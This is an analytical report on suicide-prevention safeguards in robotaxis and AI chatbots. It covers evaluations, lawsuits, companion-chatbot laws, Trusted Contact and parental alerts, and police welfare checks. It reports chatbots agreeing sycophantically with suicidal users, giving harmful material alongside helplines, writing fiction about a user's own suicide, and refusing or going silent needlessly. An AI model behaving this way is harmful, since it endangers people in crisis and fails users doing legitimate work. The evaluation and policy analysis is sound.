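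The response may depend on how staff classify the event. Under Waymo's plan, staff help with a medical event and call 911 if the rider needs it. If they observe potentially criminal behaviour, they end the trip, call 911 and may later close the rider's account. If a rider tampers with the vehicle, Waymo may report them to the police. A person in a suicidal crisis might fit any of these categories, but only in the first would staff treat them mainly as somebody who needs care. A separate procedure for people in distress would make staff less likely to respond with a penalty.

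Waymo has acted on what it sees inside its cars. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that the company disabled a car and alerted police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. In September, Waymo called police about passengers handling an assault rifle, according to *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026). TNW (2026) observes that a driverless car removes the adult in the front seat but adds cameras and a company that will call the police. A taxi driver might notice a passenger crying and ask what was wrong.

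Cabin monitoring also produces false alarms. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on the way home from a birthday party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK. On camera, a sleeping rider can look the same as an unconscious one, and a rider in despair may look neither asleep nor unconscious.

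Waymo reported more than 450,000 trips a week in January 2026. If software that looked for suicidal riders wrongly flagged riders on 0.1% of those trips, it would raise about 450 false alarms a week, or 64 a day. Staff could handle that many short conversations, but sending police each time would be much harder to justify.

### The driver as a deterrent

Without a driver, there is one fewer person whom a collision could traumatise. This is a considerable benefit, given the post-traumatic stress and lost careers that Robertson and colleagues describe among train drivers. Collisions can also physically injure people on the road. Law and colleagues cite earlier research on one type of collision between vehicles in which almost 30% of suicides injured another person and almost 4% killed someone.

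But concern for drivers may stop some people from attempting suicide. Norman, Marzano and colleagues (2023) studied this in the UK in *Factors prompting and deterring suicides on the roads*. They analysed survey answers from 340 people who had considered or attempted suicide at a road or bridge, interviewed seven people who had felt suicidal at such places, and read 2,306 online posts and 4,169 comments.

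Of the survey participants who had attempted suicide on the roads, 44% described the attempt as impulsive, opportunistic or made without prior reflection, compared with 12% in the wider survey, which covered all methods. Some interviewees had nevertheless lived with suicidal thoughts for years, so a sudden urge could follow a long period of distress. Others were drawn to the idea that fate or another person would make the final decision. Norman and colleagues concluded that measures to delay or interrupt an attempt may be particularly important on the roads, and a car that brakes reliably could be one of them.

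Forty participants who had considered the roads but attempted suicide in another way explained why they had not used a road. The most common deterrent, mentioned by 17, was the effect on others, particularly drivers and other road users. Twelve feared surviving with injuries. One interviewee said the idea of involving "an innocent" had stopped them, rather than the thought of friends or family. People in online forums used the same argument to dissuade each other.

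With only 40 answers, the true share deterred by concern for others could be between about 29% and 58%. The observed share is still almost the same as the share who mentioned the effect on others in the railway survey by Mackenzie and colleagues.

Concern for drivers had kept these 40 people from attempting suicide on the roads, but they had all gone on to attempt it by another method. If driverless cars weakened that concern, some attempts might move to the roads without the total rising. The total could still rise if the same concern stops other people from making any attempt, as the railway answers suggest it sometimes does.

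Norman and colleagues did not ask about driverless vehicles. Several reasons for concern would remain without a driver, because the car may have passengers, other motorists may crash, and passers-by, ambulance crews and remote staff may witness what happens. A visible driver plausibly matters more to someone in crisis than these less obvious people do, but nobody has shown this. An empty car also has no driver to get out and help.

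The absence of a confirmed suicide attempt involving a driverless car would be weak evidence about how common such attempts are. Motorists in Great Britain drive more than 300 billion miles a year, so the PACTS estimate of about 50 road suicides a year works out at roughly one for every six billion miles. At that rate, the expected number of suicides over 500 million miles of driverless travel would be less than 0.1. Even if the rate for driverless cars were twice as high, researchers would need about 70 billion miles to have a good chance of detecting the difference from deaths alone.

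Researchers could learn sooner by counting attempts and near misses as well as deaths. Waymo's permits allow it to run cars with or without a person in the driver's seat, and both kinds can carry the same sensors. Researchers could compare how often pedestrians deliberately step in front of each kind on the same roads at the same times of day. Assessors who did not know whether the seat was occupied would classify the incidents from the logs and, where possible, from what the pedestrian said afterwards. If such incidents were 100 times as common as deaths, about 700 million miles might be enough for the comparison.

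The study would also have to count suicides by every method in the area, since an increase on the roads could reflect a shift from other methods. Metro lines that have switched to driverless trains offer another comparison, but operators often install platform screen doors at the same time, so researchers would need lines that added the doors years before or after the switch.

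## How chatbots recognise and answer users who seek harm

A chatbot has to work out what a user means before it can respond well, whereas a driverless car can brake for a person without knowing why they are in the road. The chatbot also has little to respond with except words.

### What users ask for

Some people in a suicidal crisis ask a chatbot for information that would make an attempt easier. The chatbot can refuse, but if it then ends the conversation, it leaves someone who has just revealed that they may be in danger.

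Other users want encouragement. A man who writes that his children would be better off without him may hope the chatbot will agree, or may badly want it to disagree. He isn't asking for information that the chatbot could withhold, but agreeing with him could do serious harm. Chatbots are prone to this mistake because they tend to go along with what users say, which is known as sycophancy.

Many people only want to talk. A woman who says her evenings have been unbearable since her divorce, for example, has not asked for anything dangerous, so the chatbot has no request to refuse.

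A single conversation can contain all of these requests, and a chatbot can handle one well and another badly in the same reply. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models may urge a user to seek support while supplying the harmful material they asked for. Such a reply would pass a test that only checks for a helpline number.

Company policies mainly bar chatbots from giving harmful information or encouragement, but still allow discussion. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini chatbot prohibit instructions for suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's published instructions for its chatbot, Claude, allow it to discuss almost any topic factually. Anthropic tells Claude to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and an uncomfortable or hypothetical request does not meet that test.

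### The layers behind a reply

The first layer is the model's training. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, checked them with outside experts, trained the model to follow them and measured the results. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's replies.

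These guides build on OpenAI's broader *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, which lists preventing serious harm to users among its goals. OpenAI revised it that October so that models would pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. A year later, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

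The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec explains how a model should use the conversation and its memories of the user to understand what the user intends, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could matter a great deal if a user who described a suicide attempt last month asks an ordinary-looking question about medicines today.

The five values can conflict. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. This is close to the consent view, but the document also sets firm safety boundaries, so respecting a user's agency does not oblige the model to help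 with a suicide attempt. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. A suicidal adult who calmly refuses help is a difficult case.

A company can also give the model standing instructions for a particular app, called a system prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the system prompt from its consumer website than without it. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, found that apart from their helpline banners, consumer apps were not generally safer than the versions supplied to developers. These results may not conflict, because Anthropic tested many kinds of harmful requests on its own model, while Transluce tested mental health conversations across several companies.

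Another layer is the classifier, a separate program that scans the conversation for signs of risk. In 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The company said this model applied its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). At Anthropic, a classifier can trigger a banner with helplines. Because the banner does not depend on the model's reply, the user may see it even if the model fails to detect the danger. Some services can also involve other people, for example through ChatGPT's optional Trusted Contact feature.

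Extra layers help most when they fail on different messages. Suppose a model answers 9% of difficult messages badly and a classifier misses 20% of them. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1.8% of the messages (0.09 × 0.20). But a remark vague enough for the model to misread may be misclassified too. If the classifier missed every message that the model answered badly, both would fail on 9%, and those users would get a bad answer and no banner.

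### Evidence of intent in text

A chatbot may learn from a few sentences that a user has recently lost their job and stopped answering their sister's calls, which a platform camera cannot detect. It can also see how the user's mood has changed since last week and whether they mention plans for next week.

Even so, users' intentions are "often genuinely ambiguous", as Anthropic puts it. A novelist and a person in crisis could write the same scene. Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing even when details suggested that it might be about the user's own suicide. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that a friend had shown her fiction Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

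Refusing all fiction about suicide would fail novelists and people who write about their pain to cope with it. A chatbot can help with a character's grief or a family's life after a death while leaving out anything that would make an attempt easier. It can also ask how the writer is, which a novelist who is fine can answer in a few seconds.

Dark humour, factual questions and expressions of grief can all be ambiguous. Someone who says a meeting made them want to die is probably just bored, but a person who makes such jokes every night may be checking whether anyone will take them seriously. A nursing student's factual question can look just like one from somebody hiding their distress. A widow who writes that she wants to be with her husband may mean only that she misses him, or she may be thinking of ending her life. Gently asking her which she means is the kindest and most informative reply.

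A long conversation gives a chatbot more evidence, but the chatbot can lose track of it. *TherapyProbe* (2026), a catalogue of failures found in simulated conversations, describes "crisis fatigue", in which a chatbot treats repeated distress as routine and misses that it is getting worse. It also describes chatbots that recognise a direct statement of suicidal intent but miss an indirect one. The simulations were designed to find failures, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

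The same limit applies to the 20 long conversations in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). Trained testers exchanged about 40 messages each way with one Google model while trying to make it fail. Eighteen of the conversations contained at least one violation. Sycophantic engagement occurred in 15 and emotional dependency in ten, which suggests that a model can fail in a long conversation by agreeing too much as well as by giving a dangerous answer.

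### How many users show signs of risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) still relied on these figures to estimate that more than a million weekly users discussed suicide and self-harm.

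The estimates could be too high or too low. OpenAI warned that they might change significantly, and that a system sensitive enough to be useful will inevitably produce some false positives. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of all users, those people would make up two-thirds of the estimated 0.15%. It would also miss anyone who gave no sign of their distress.

These signs are still far more common among users than suicide attempts are among metro passengers, so a classifier's alarms would be right more often than a camera's. With 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, about one alarm in eight would concern a user who had shown such signs, though not necessarily one who was about to attempt suicide. That is accurate enough for displaying a helpline number, which would barely inconvenience the other seven users.

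### Dangerous answers and missing help

In an early test of three chatbots, McBain and colleagues found inconsistent answers to questions of intermediate risk, according to PsyPost. Scienceline's *Chatbots created for mental health support are struggling to respond* (2026) describes a later test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. Moen's *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (2026) reports that none of them, including the mental health chatbots, met the full standard for responding to a crisis.

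OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). OpenAI reported that the new model met the company's standard 91% of the time in an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. In a separate review of 630 responses, clinicians judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o.

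OpenAI chose hard cases, so ordinary users should encounter fewer failures than these results suggest. But the company also wrote the standard for judging replies. Its clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a model can score highly even when clinicians disagree about what a good reply is.

Transluce ran a much larger independent evaluation. It generated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they did more than older models to connect people with human support. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task to help with.

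OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, which should have made its simulated users more lifelike. Transluce was testing these companies' products, so working with them could raise doubts about its independence, but it published the data and a template of its agreements with them. A more important limit is that simulated users cannot get better or worse after the conversation ends.

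Avoiding harmful answers is only part of a good response. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) assesses how chatbots respond to simulated users who may be suicidal. Rein and colleagues took this further by having clinicians write the users' messages for 718 conversations and set separate criteria for each, heavily revising drafts by an AI model. Twenty-five models each answered the full set three times. Three AI judges, at least one of which was also among the 25 models, decided by majority whether each reply met each criterion, and more important criteria counted for more. A second panel with no judge in common produced almost the same ranking of the models.

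The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. Replies that clinicians had written or revised scored 98.7%, though the clinicians could see the criteria and the models could not. The models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving active help:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
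| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to practical help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer figure matters least, because the template used to draft the criteria called for one in every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it. The de-escalation figure is more troubling, because a reply can be warm and harmless without making the situation less dangerous.

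When a model recognised the crisis fully, it still missed at least one recommended step towards practical help 35.3% of the time. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, usually in the final reply. The other 5.5% offered none, which works out at about 2% of all the conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis. Generic or incomplete guidance was a much more common fault.

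The models also did not do noticeably better as the danger became more immediate. Their average score was 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm or suicide and 71.9% when the user was acting on it.

The scores also favour long replies, which have more chances to meet each criterion. The top model's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the whole group, and adjusting for length moved the model from first place to seventh. A reply that long takes about three minutes to read, which may be too much for a person who can barely concentrate. In Owens and colleagues' interviews, a stranger's calm presence mattered more than what the stranger said.

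### Needless refusals and misplaced helplines

These tests mostly measure how chatbots treat people in trouble. Nepal and colleagues found that 99.7% of their conversations included a referral to outside help in the first reply. But every simulated user had disclosed suicidal thoughts, so a program that sent a helpline number to everyone would have scored 100%. A fair test also needs users who are joking, grieving or writing novels.

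There is some evidence that models give crisis replies when they are not appropriate. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) examined models in simulated therapy exercises. In prolonged exposure therapy, a patient deliberately revisits a traumatic memory and learns that the distress is bearable. In 274 flagged cases, models mentioned crisis lines or emergency services where this was clinically inappropriate. Three of the models also told the patient "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their replies, which can undermine the exercise. A fourth did so in only 1.6%, so models can avoid this.

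These results show that a phrase that is harmless in most conversations can be wrong in some. They do not measure how often ordinary users get a needless helpline message, because few people use a chatbot for exposure therapy.

Companies have reported progress in reducing outright refusals. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model. That rate covers all kinds of harmless requests, though, so a model could have a low overall rate and still refuse many students who ask about suicide prevention.

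A filter can also make both kinds of mistake at once. One model that Rein and colleagues tested returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. It gave no reply in 34.2% of those in which the user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A benchmark that rewarded refusals would have counted every missing reply as a success, but an agitated person who gets no answer may feel completely alone.

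### A helpline message or continued conversation

A scripted helpline message is short, and a clinician can check every word in advance. It gives the number of a helpline where a person can do things a chatbot cannot, and its wording will not drift into agreeing with the user after an hour of conversation. If a company could offer only one form of support, this would probably be the safest.

But many people who are given a crisis line number will not call it. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line information while searching online about suicide went on to call. Many patients discharged after a suicidal crisis do not attend follow-up care, and those with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Because people often refuse referrals, a chatbot needs something to say when they do.

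*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that if a chatbot withdraws from the conversation when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, that person may feel dismissed or be discouraged from seeking further help. Someone who has just disclosed these thoughts for the first time may conclude that doing so was a mistake.

Continuing the conversation also carries risks. Among the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending help sooner after users declined it tended to present themselves more often as the user's source of support. The rank correlation between persistence and this behaviour was −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Someone who finds a chatbot comforting may have less reason to confide in a friend. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment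 to ChatGPT, the same share as showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Continuing to recommend help is a poor substitute for asking whether the user is safe. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash went on recommending help longer than any other chatbot, but after the simulated user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as persistent and did so in 90.7% of its replies. Asking that often during a chat about medieval castles could become irritating, but a person who changes the subject may still be in danger.

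Volunteer training offers a better model than either extreme. Nepal and colleagues describe programmes that teach people to ask directly about suicide, persuade a person at risk to accept help and connect them with it. A chatbot following this approach would stay in the conversation, ask what was putting the user off getting help and suggest it again if the danger grew. If a user said a helpline had once kept her waiting for an hour, the chatbot could suggest a text service or help her write a message to her brother.

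None of the 17 chatbots managed all of this. They responded somewhat to severity, returning to the referral after the change of subject in 68% of conversations that opened with suicidal intent and 40% of those that opened with a passive wish to be dead. But in all five pairs of successive versions, the newer one was quicker to stop recommending help. Whether that is worse depends on what the newer versions did instead and how real people would respond. The simulated user always refused help in the same words and could never be persuaded, so the study cannot show which approach would lead more people to accept help.

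### The lawsuits

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply to the court that November, it argued that he had misused the service and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

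Even if OpenAI's count is correct, it would not decide the case, because a chatbot can recommend help and do harm in the same conversation. Harmful messages alone would not prove that the chatbot caused his death, either.

Relatives of people who died by suicide have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots urged those people towards self-harm, which both companies deny, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

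Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states' attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and either helped users kill themselves or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. These cases could be quite different from the families' suits, because a claim about how a company described its product may not require proof that a particular conversation caused a particular death.

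Recent evaluations are of limited use to courts deciding older cases. Transluce could test models such as GPT-4o only through the developer API, because the consumer apps no longer offered them. Those apps may have had different instructions and safeguards when the models were available there. A court therefore needs a record of the safeguards in place at the time of the events in the case.

### Companion chatbot laws

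New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including by referring users to a crisis service. The companion must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

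California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to publish details of the protocol. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. People who suffer an injury because an operator breaks the law can sue for damages.

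Both laws cover chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship with the user, and exclude ordinary customer service programs. According to Moen, three states had passed laws by October 2026 on how chatbots respond to a crisis, and two of those states require a crisis protocol. Jordan News reports that Congress is also moving towards regulation.

The main weakness of the protocol laws is that they concentrate on the first referral. Nepal and colleagues point out that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do when a user refuses that referral. A duty to refer is still worthwhile, especially for small companies that might otherwise do nothing. But all 17 chatbots in their study gave a referral, so the duty would not have distinguished the better chatbots from the worse.

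A more detailed law could do harm if it prescribed the wrong reply. Legislators could instead require companies to test how their chatbots respond when a user refuses help and to publish the results, without dictating how often a chatbot must repeat itself.

### Data that would show whether safeguards reduce harm

From July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. A rise in that number could mean that more users were in distress, that detection had improved, or that the chatbot had started sending helpline numbers to people who were joking. To interpret the rise, the state would also need the number of users, an independent check of flagged and unflagged conversations, and the share of referrals that led someone to contact a service.

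Counting deaths that followed conversations with a chatbot also cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the overall risk of suicide. If a service had 700 million weekly users and they died by suicide at the same rate as people in England and Wales, about 1,500 would die each week even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it beforehand. This does not weaken a lawsuit that relies on what a chatbot wrote. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, which concluded that it remains unclear how often harms such as sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

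The best test would compare safeguards that clinicians already consider acceptable, so that nobody went without help. A company could randomly assign consenting adults to a helpline message followed by ordinary supportive conversation, or to the same message followed by questions about what was stopping them from contacting the helpline. Independent researchers would then ask both groups whether they had contacted anyone, harmed themselves or attempted suicide. The researchers would also need to follow up people who stopped using the chatbot, who might have recovered, given up on it or died.

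If 5% of participants would otherwise attempt suicide within three months, and the better reply reduced this by a tenth, the trial would need about 57,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the researchers counted only deaths, they would need to follow about 2.7 million people for a year, assuming a yearly suicide rate of 110 per 100,000 in the group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the first trial if enough of them agreed to take part.

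Companies could publish other useful figures much sooner. With users' permission, they could give a random sample of conversations to clinicians who did not know what the classifier had decided. The sample would have to include many conversations the classifier had not flagged, or it would show the false positives but none of the people the system missed. The clinicians could also mark replies that ended a conversation needlessly, which a count of dangerous answers would leave out.

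## Who should be told, and does telling them help?

When software flags a conversation as dangerous, the chatbot company can tell someone other than the user or tell no one else. The people or services it could tell can do very different things for the user, who may not have agreed to involve them.

| Recipient | Who brings them in | What they can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | The company | Dismiss false alarms and pass on real ones | A stranger reads a private conversation |
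| Chosen contact | The user, in advance | Ring, visit or keep the person company | May be asleep or unsure what to do |
| Parent | The family, by linking accounts | Stay with the teenager, make the home safer and arrange care | May be part of what is wrong |
| Crisis line | The user, by calling | Talk at any hour and sometimes send help | Many people do not call |
| Police | The company, a crisis line or a worried friend | Find the person and enter the home | May use force or detain the person |

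### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began to offer adults an optional alert to somebody they know. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user names one other adult, such as a friend, relative or carer, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role. The feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious safety concern.
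4. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests ways to begin.
5. Specially trained staff review the situation, which OpenAI tries to do in under an hour.
6. If they think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and encourages the contact to check in, but includes no transcript or other details of the chat.

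Users consent when they enroll, but that consent may not take effect until months later. They accept that OpenAI's staff may read a conversation and that the contact may learn from a message what it was about. The contact agrees only to receive such messages and can leave at any time. OpenAI has the contact's email address before the contact agrees to anything, because the user must supply it for the invitation.

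After a flag, the user gets a warning but isn't asked for permission again. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if the user receives no warning, no reviewer will see the conversation and no alert will go out. Samaritans Radar, by contrast, searched people's posts without their knowledge.

The scope of the alerts is less clear. The May announcement mentions self-harm, but the help page mentions only suicide. A user who injures herself to cope with distress, but does not want to die, may not know whether her sister would be alerted.

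An hour is quick for someone who has been planning for days but slow for someone in immediate danger. OpenAI tells users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it alone. The company also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe.

Human review limits how far the feature could grow. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so if OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 0.15% still holds, about 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them had a contact and the software flagged each of them once, reviewers would receive about 15,000 conversations a week, or 89 an hour. At ten minutes each, OpenAI would need about 15 reviewers on duty at all times. If all 1.5 million had a contact, it would need about 1,500, or it would have to flag fewer conversations.

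### People who never enrol

ChatGPT cannot alert anyone for a user who has named nobody, but it can still respond supportively and suggest contacting a loved one or a helpline. Some of the users who go without alerts will have nobody to name, and isolation can make a crisis worse.

Others don't know the feature exists. When NPR looked into it in September 2026, the reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account did not hear about it either, and the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said ChatGPT may suggest the feature to a user who seems to be struggling.

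Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer everyone the chance to name a contact before an emergency. Doctors' surgeries already ask new patients for an emergency contact, and a similar question at sign-up would take a few seconds. People who have lived through suicidal crises seem to like the idea. Members of peer support groups told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside in focus groups that they wanted to choose someone while they were thinking clearly.

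Those people already knew how much company could help. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman doubts that a chatbot can persuade people to confide in someone if they have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because many of them believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. A therapist can work through that belief with a patient and help choose the right person to tell, but a settings menu can't.

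So far, the evidence that chatbot alerts help is indirect. Survivors in earlier research valued contact with other people, and a friend's phone call interrupted at least one crisis. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers, and neither its announcement nor its help page includes an error rate or the number of contacts who got in touch after an alert.

### Parents of teenagers

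According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), since August 2026 OpenAI has automatically given a version of ChatGPT with extra protections to users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. But parents get alerts only if they have linked their account to the teenager's, so a 14-year-old whose parents have never heard of the feature gets the other protections but no alert.

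A teenager has less say than an adult over who receives the alert. This is easier to justify for a child whose parents are responsible for their care and can take them to a doctor that evening than for a 17-year-old girl whose father hits her. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to get the alert when telling a parent might be dangerous.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) provides the only independent test of these alerts in the evidence considered here. Testers posed as teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. In wider testing over several weeks, the group received four alerts. Two came within an hour, one came three hours after the first serious disclosure, and one came three days after. None gave the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell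 whether it had happened an hour or a day earlier.

OpenAI disputes the result. It says most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Common Sense Media checked, found that this could apply to some of its accounts but not to others, and stood by its conclusion. The group receives funding from OpenAI, so it has no obvious reason to be harsh.

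Even if only six of the accounts were fully active, six conversations without an alert would suggest that alerts follow fewer than about 40% of such conversations. But testers following a script may not write as real teenagers do, so this estimate can't replace OpenAI's own figures, though it is a reason for OpenAI to publish them. Common Sense Media also found that some mental health apps designed for teenagers called a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure, so faster alerts are possible, at least for a smaller service.

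When OpenAI announced parental controls, it said that it might involve the police in a rare emergency if it couldn't reach a parent, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI To Roll Out ChatGPT For Under-18 Users With Parental Control*.

### Crisis lines

When a chatbot gives a user the number of a crisis line, the user decides whether to call. Crisis lines differ in what they may do during the call. Counsellors on 988, the US national line, may send emergency services without the caller's agreement if they believe that a life is in immediate danger and that nothing less will keep the caller safe. The service estimates that fewer than 2% of contacts involve emergency services, including some where the caller wants the help. Samaritans keeps calls confidential except in limited circumstances.

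Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported in 2016 on 491 American calls in which the counsellor had judged the danger to be imminent. The counsellor and the caller worked together on keeping the caller safe in 76.4% of the calls, and the counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6%. A few calls involved both. The figures don't measure whether either response saved anyone, but they suggest that most people will accept help from a trained person even when the danger is greatest. A company that goes straight to the police gives up the chance to offer that help first.

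When chatbots recommend a crisis line, they could tell users in a sentence what to expect from it. Some people avoid calling because they fear that an ambulance or a police car will arrive, and most of them would be reassured to learn how often that happens.

### Facebook's alerts to police

Facebook's programme sent its alerts to the emergency services. Its software rated words and phrases in posts for risk, moderators reviewed what it flagged, and a specialised team decided whether to ask local first responders to check on the person. Facebook told Marks that the team included people who had worked in law enforcement or on suicide hotlines. In November 2017, after more than 100 such checks, Facebook announced that it would extend the programme to most of the countries where it operated, but not to the European Union.

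Marks cites a Telegraph headline from January 2019 in which Nick Clegg, then a Facebook executive, claimed that the company had saved "thousands" from suicide. There had been at least 3,500 police visits, but these alone are unlikely to have saved that many people, so he may have been counting other kinds of help. In 2015, about 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide, and 1.4 million, or one in seven of them, attempted it. Marks puts non-fatal attempts at 20 to 25 times the number of deaths. If the 3,500 people had faced similar risks, about 500 would have attempted suicide within a year and about 20 would have died. Even if they had been ten times as likely to die, a programme that prevented every death would have saved about 200.

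Saving 200 people, or 20, would still be a great good, and the next question is how many people the visits harmed. Marks describes several American cases in which a request for help ended in violence:

- In 2014, a mother asked Dallas police to help take her son, Jason Harrison, to hospital for psychiatric care. He came to the door holding a small screwdriver, and two officers shot him dead.
- In January 2018, a caller reported that John Albers, a high school student, had threatened suicide during a video chat. An officer fired 13 shots into the family's minivan as it left the garage, killing him.
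- In May 2018, people who had seen worrying tweets by the former intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning called the police. Three officers entered her flat with their guns drawn.

No AI system raised the alarm in these cases, but an alarm from one would bring the same police. The cases show how badly a visit can go, but not how often that happens. Even if Facebook had known that none of its first 3,500 visits killed anyone, the true rate of deaths could have been as high as about one in 1,200 visits. Sending unarmed mental health workers instead would reduce this danger, but a company with users in a hundred countries cannot assume that every country has such a team.

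An alert can also weaken a person's legal protection. American police may enter a home without a warrant if they reasonably believe they must to prevent physical harm. Marks argues that a prediction of unknown accuracy is too weak a basis for that belief.

### Involuntary admission and later suicide

A police visit may lead to a hospital admission the person does not want. A doctor who doubts the original alert may still admit the person because, as Marks points out, overriding a prediction could expose the doctor to a malpractice claim if the person later attempted suicide.

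According to research Marks cites, the risk of suicide is higher than usual shortly after people enter or leave a psychiatric hospital. He thinks the trauma of unnecessary confinement may add to the risk. But hospitals admit people who are already in danger, so one would expect more deaths among them even if admission helped.

Suppose that 1,000 people would each have a 5% chance of dying by suicide if they stayed at home, and that admission to hospital reduces this to 4%. Admission therefore saves ten lives. But if the people whom doctors send home have a 1% chance, admitted patients will still die by suicide four times as often, and a simple comparison will make admission look harmful. Adjusting for diagnosis and past attempts only partly corrects this, since a doctor may admit someone because of a look or a remark that was never recorded.

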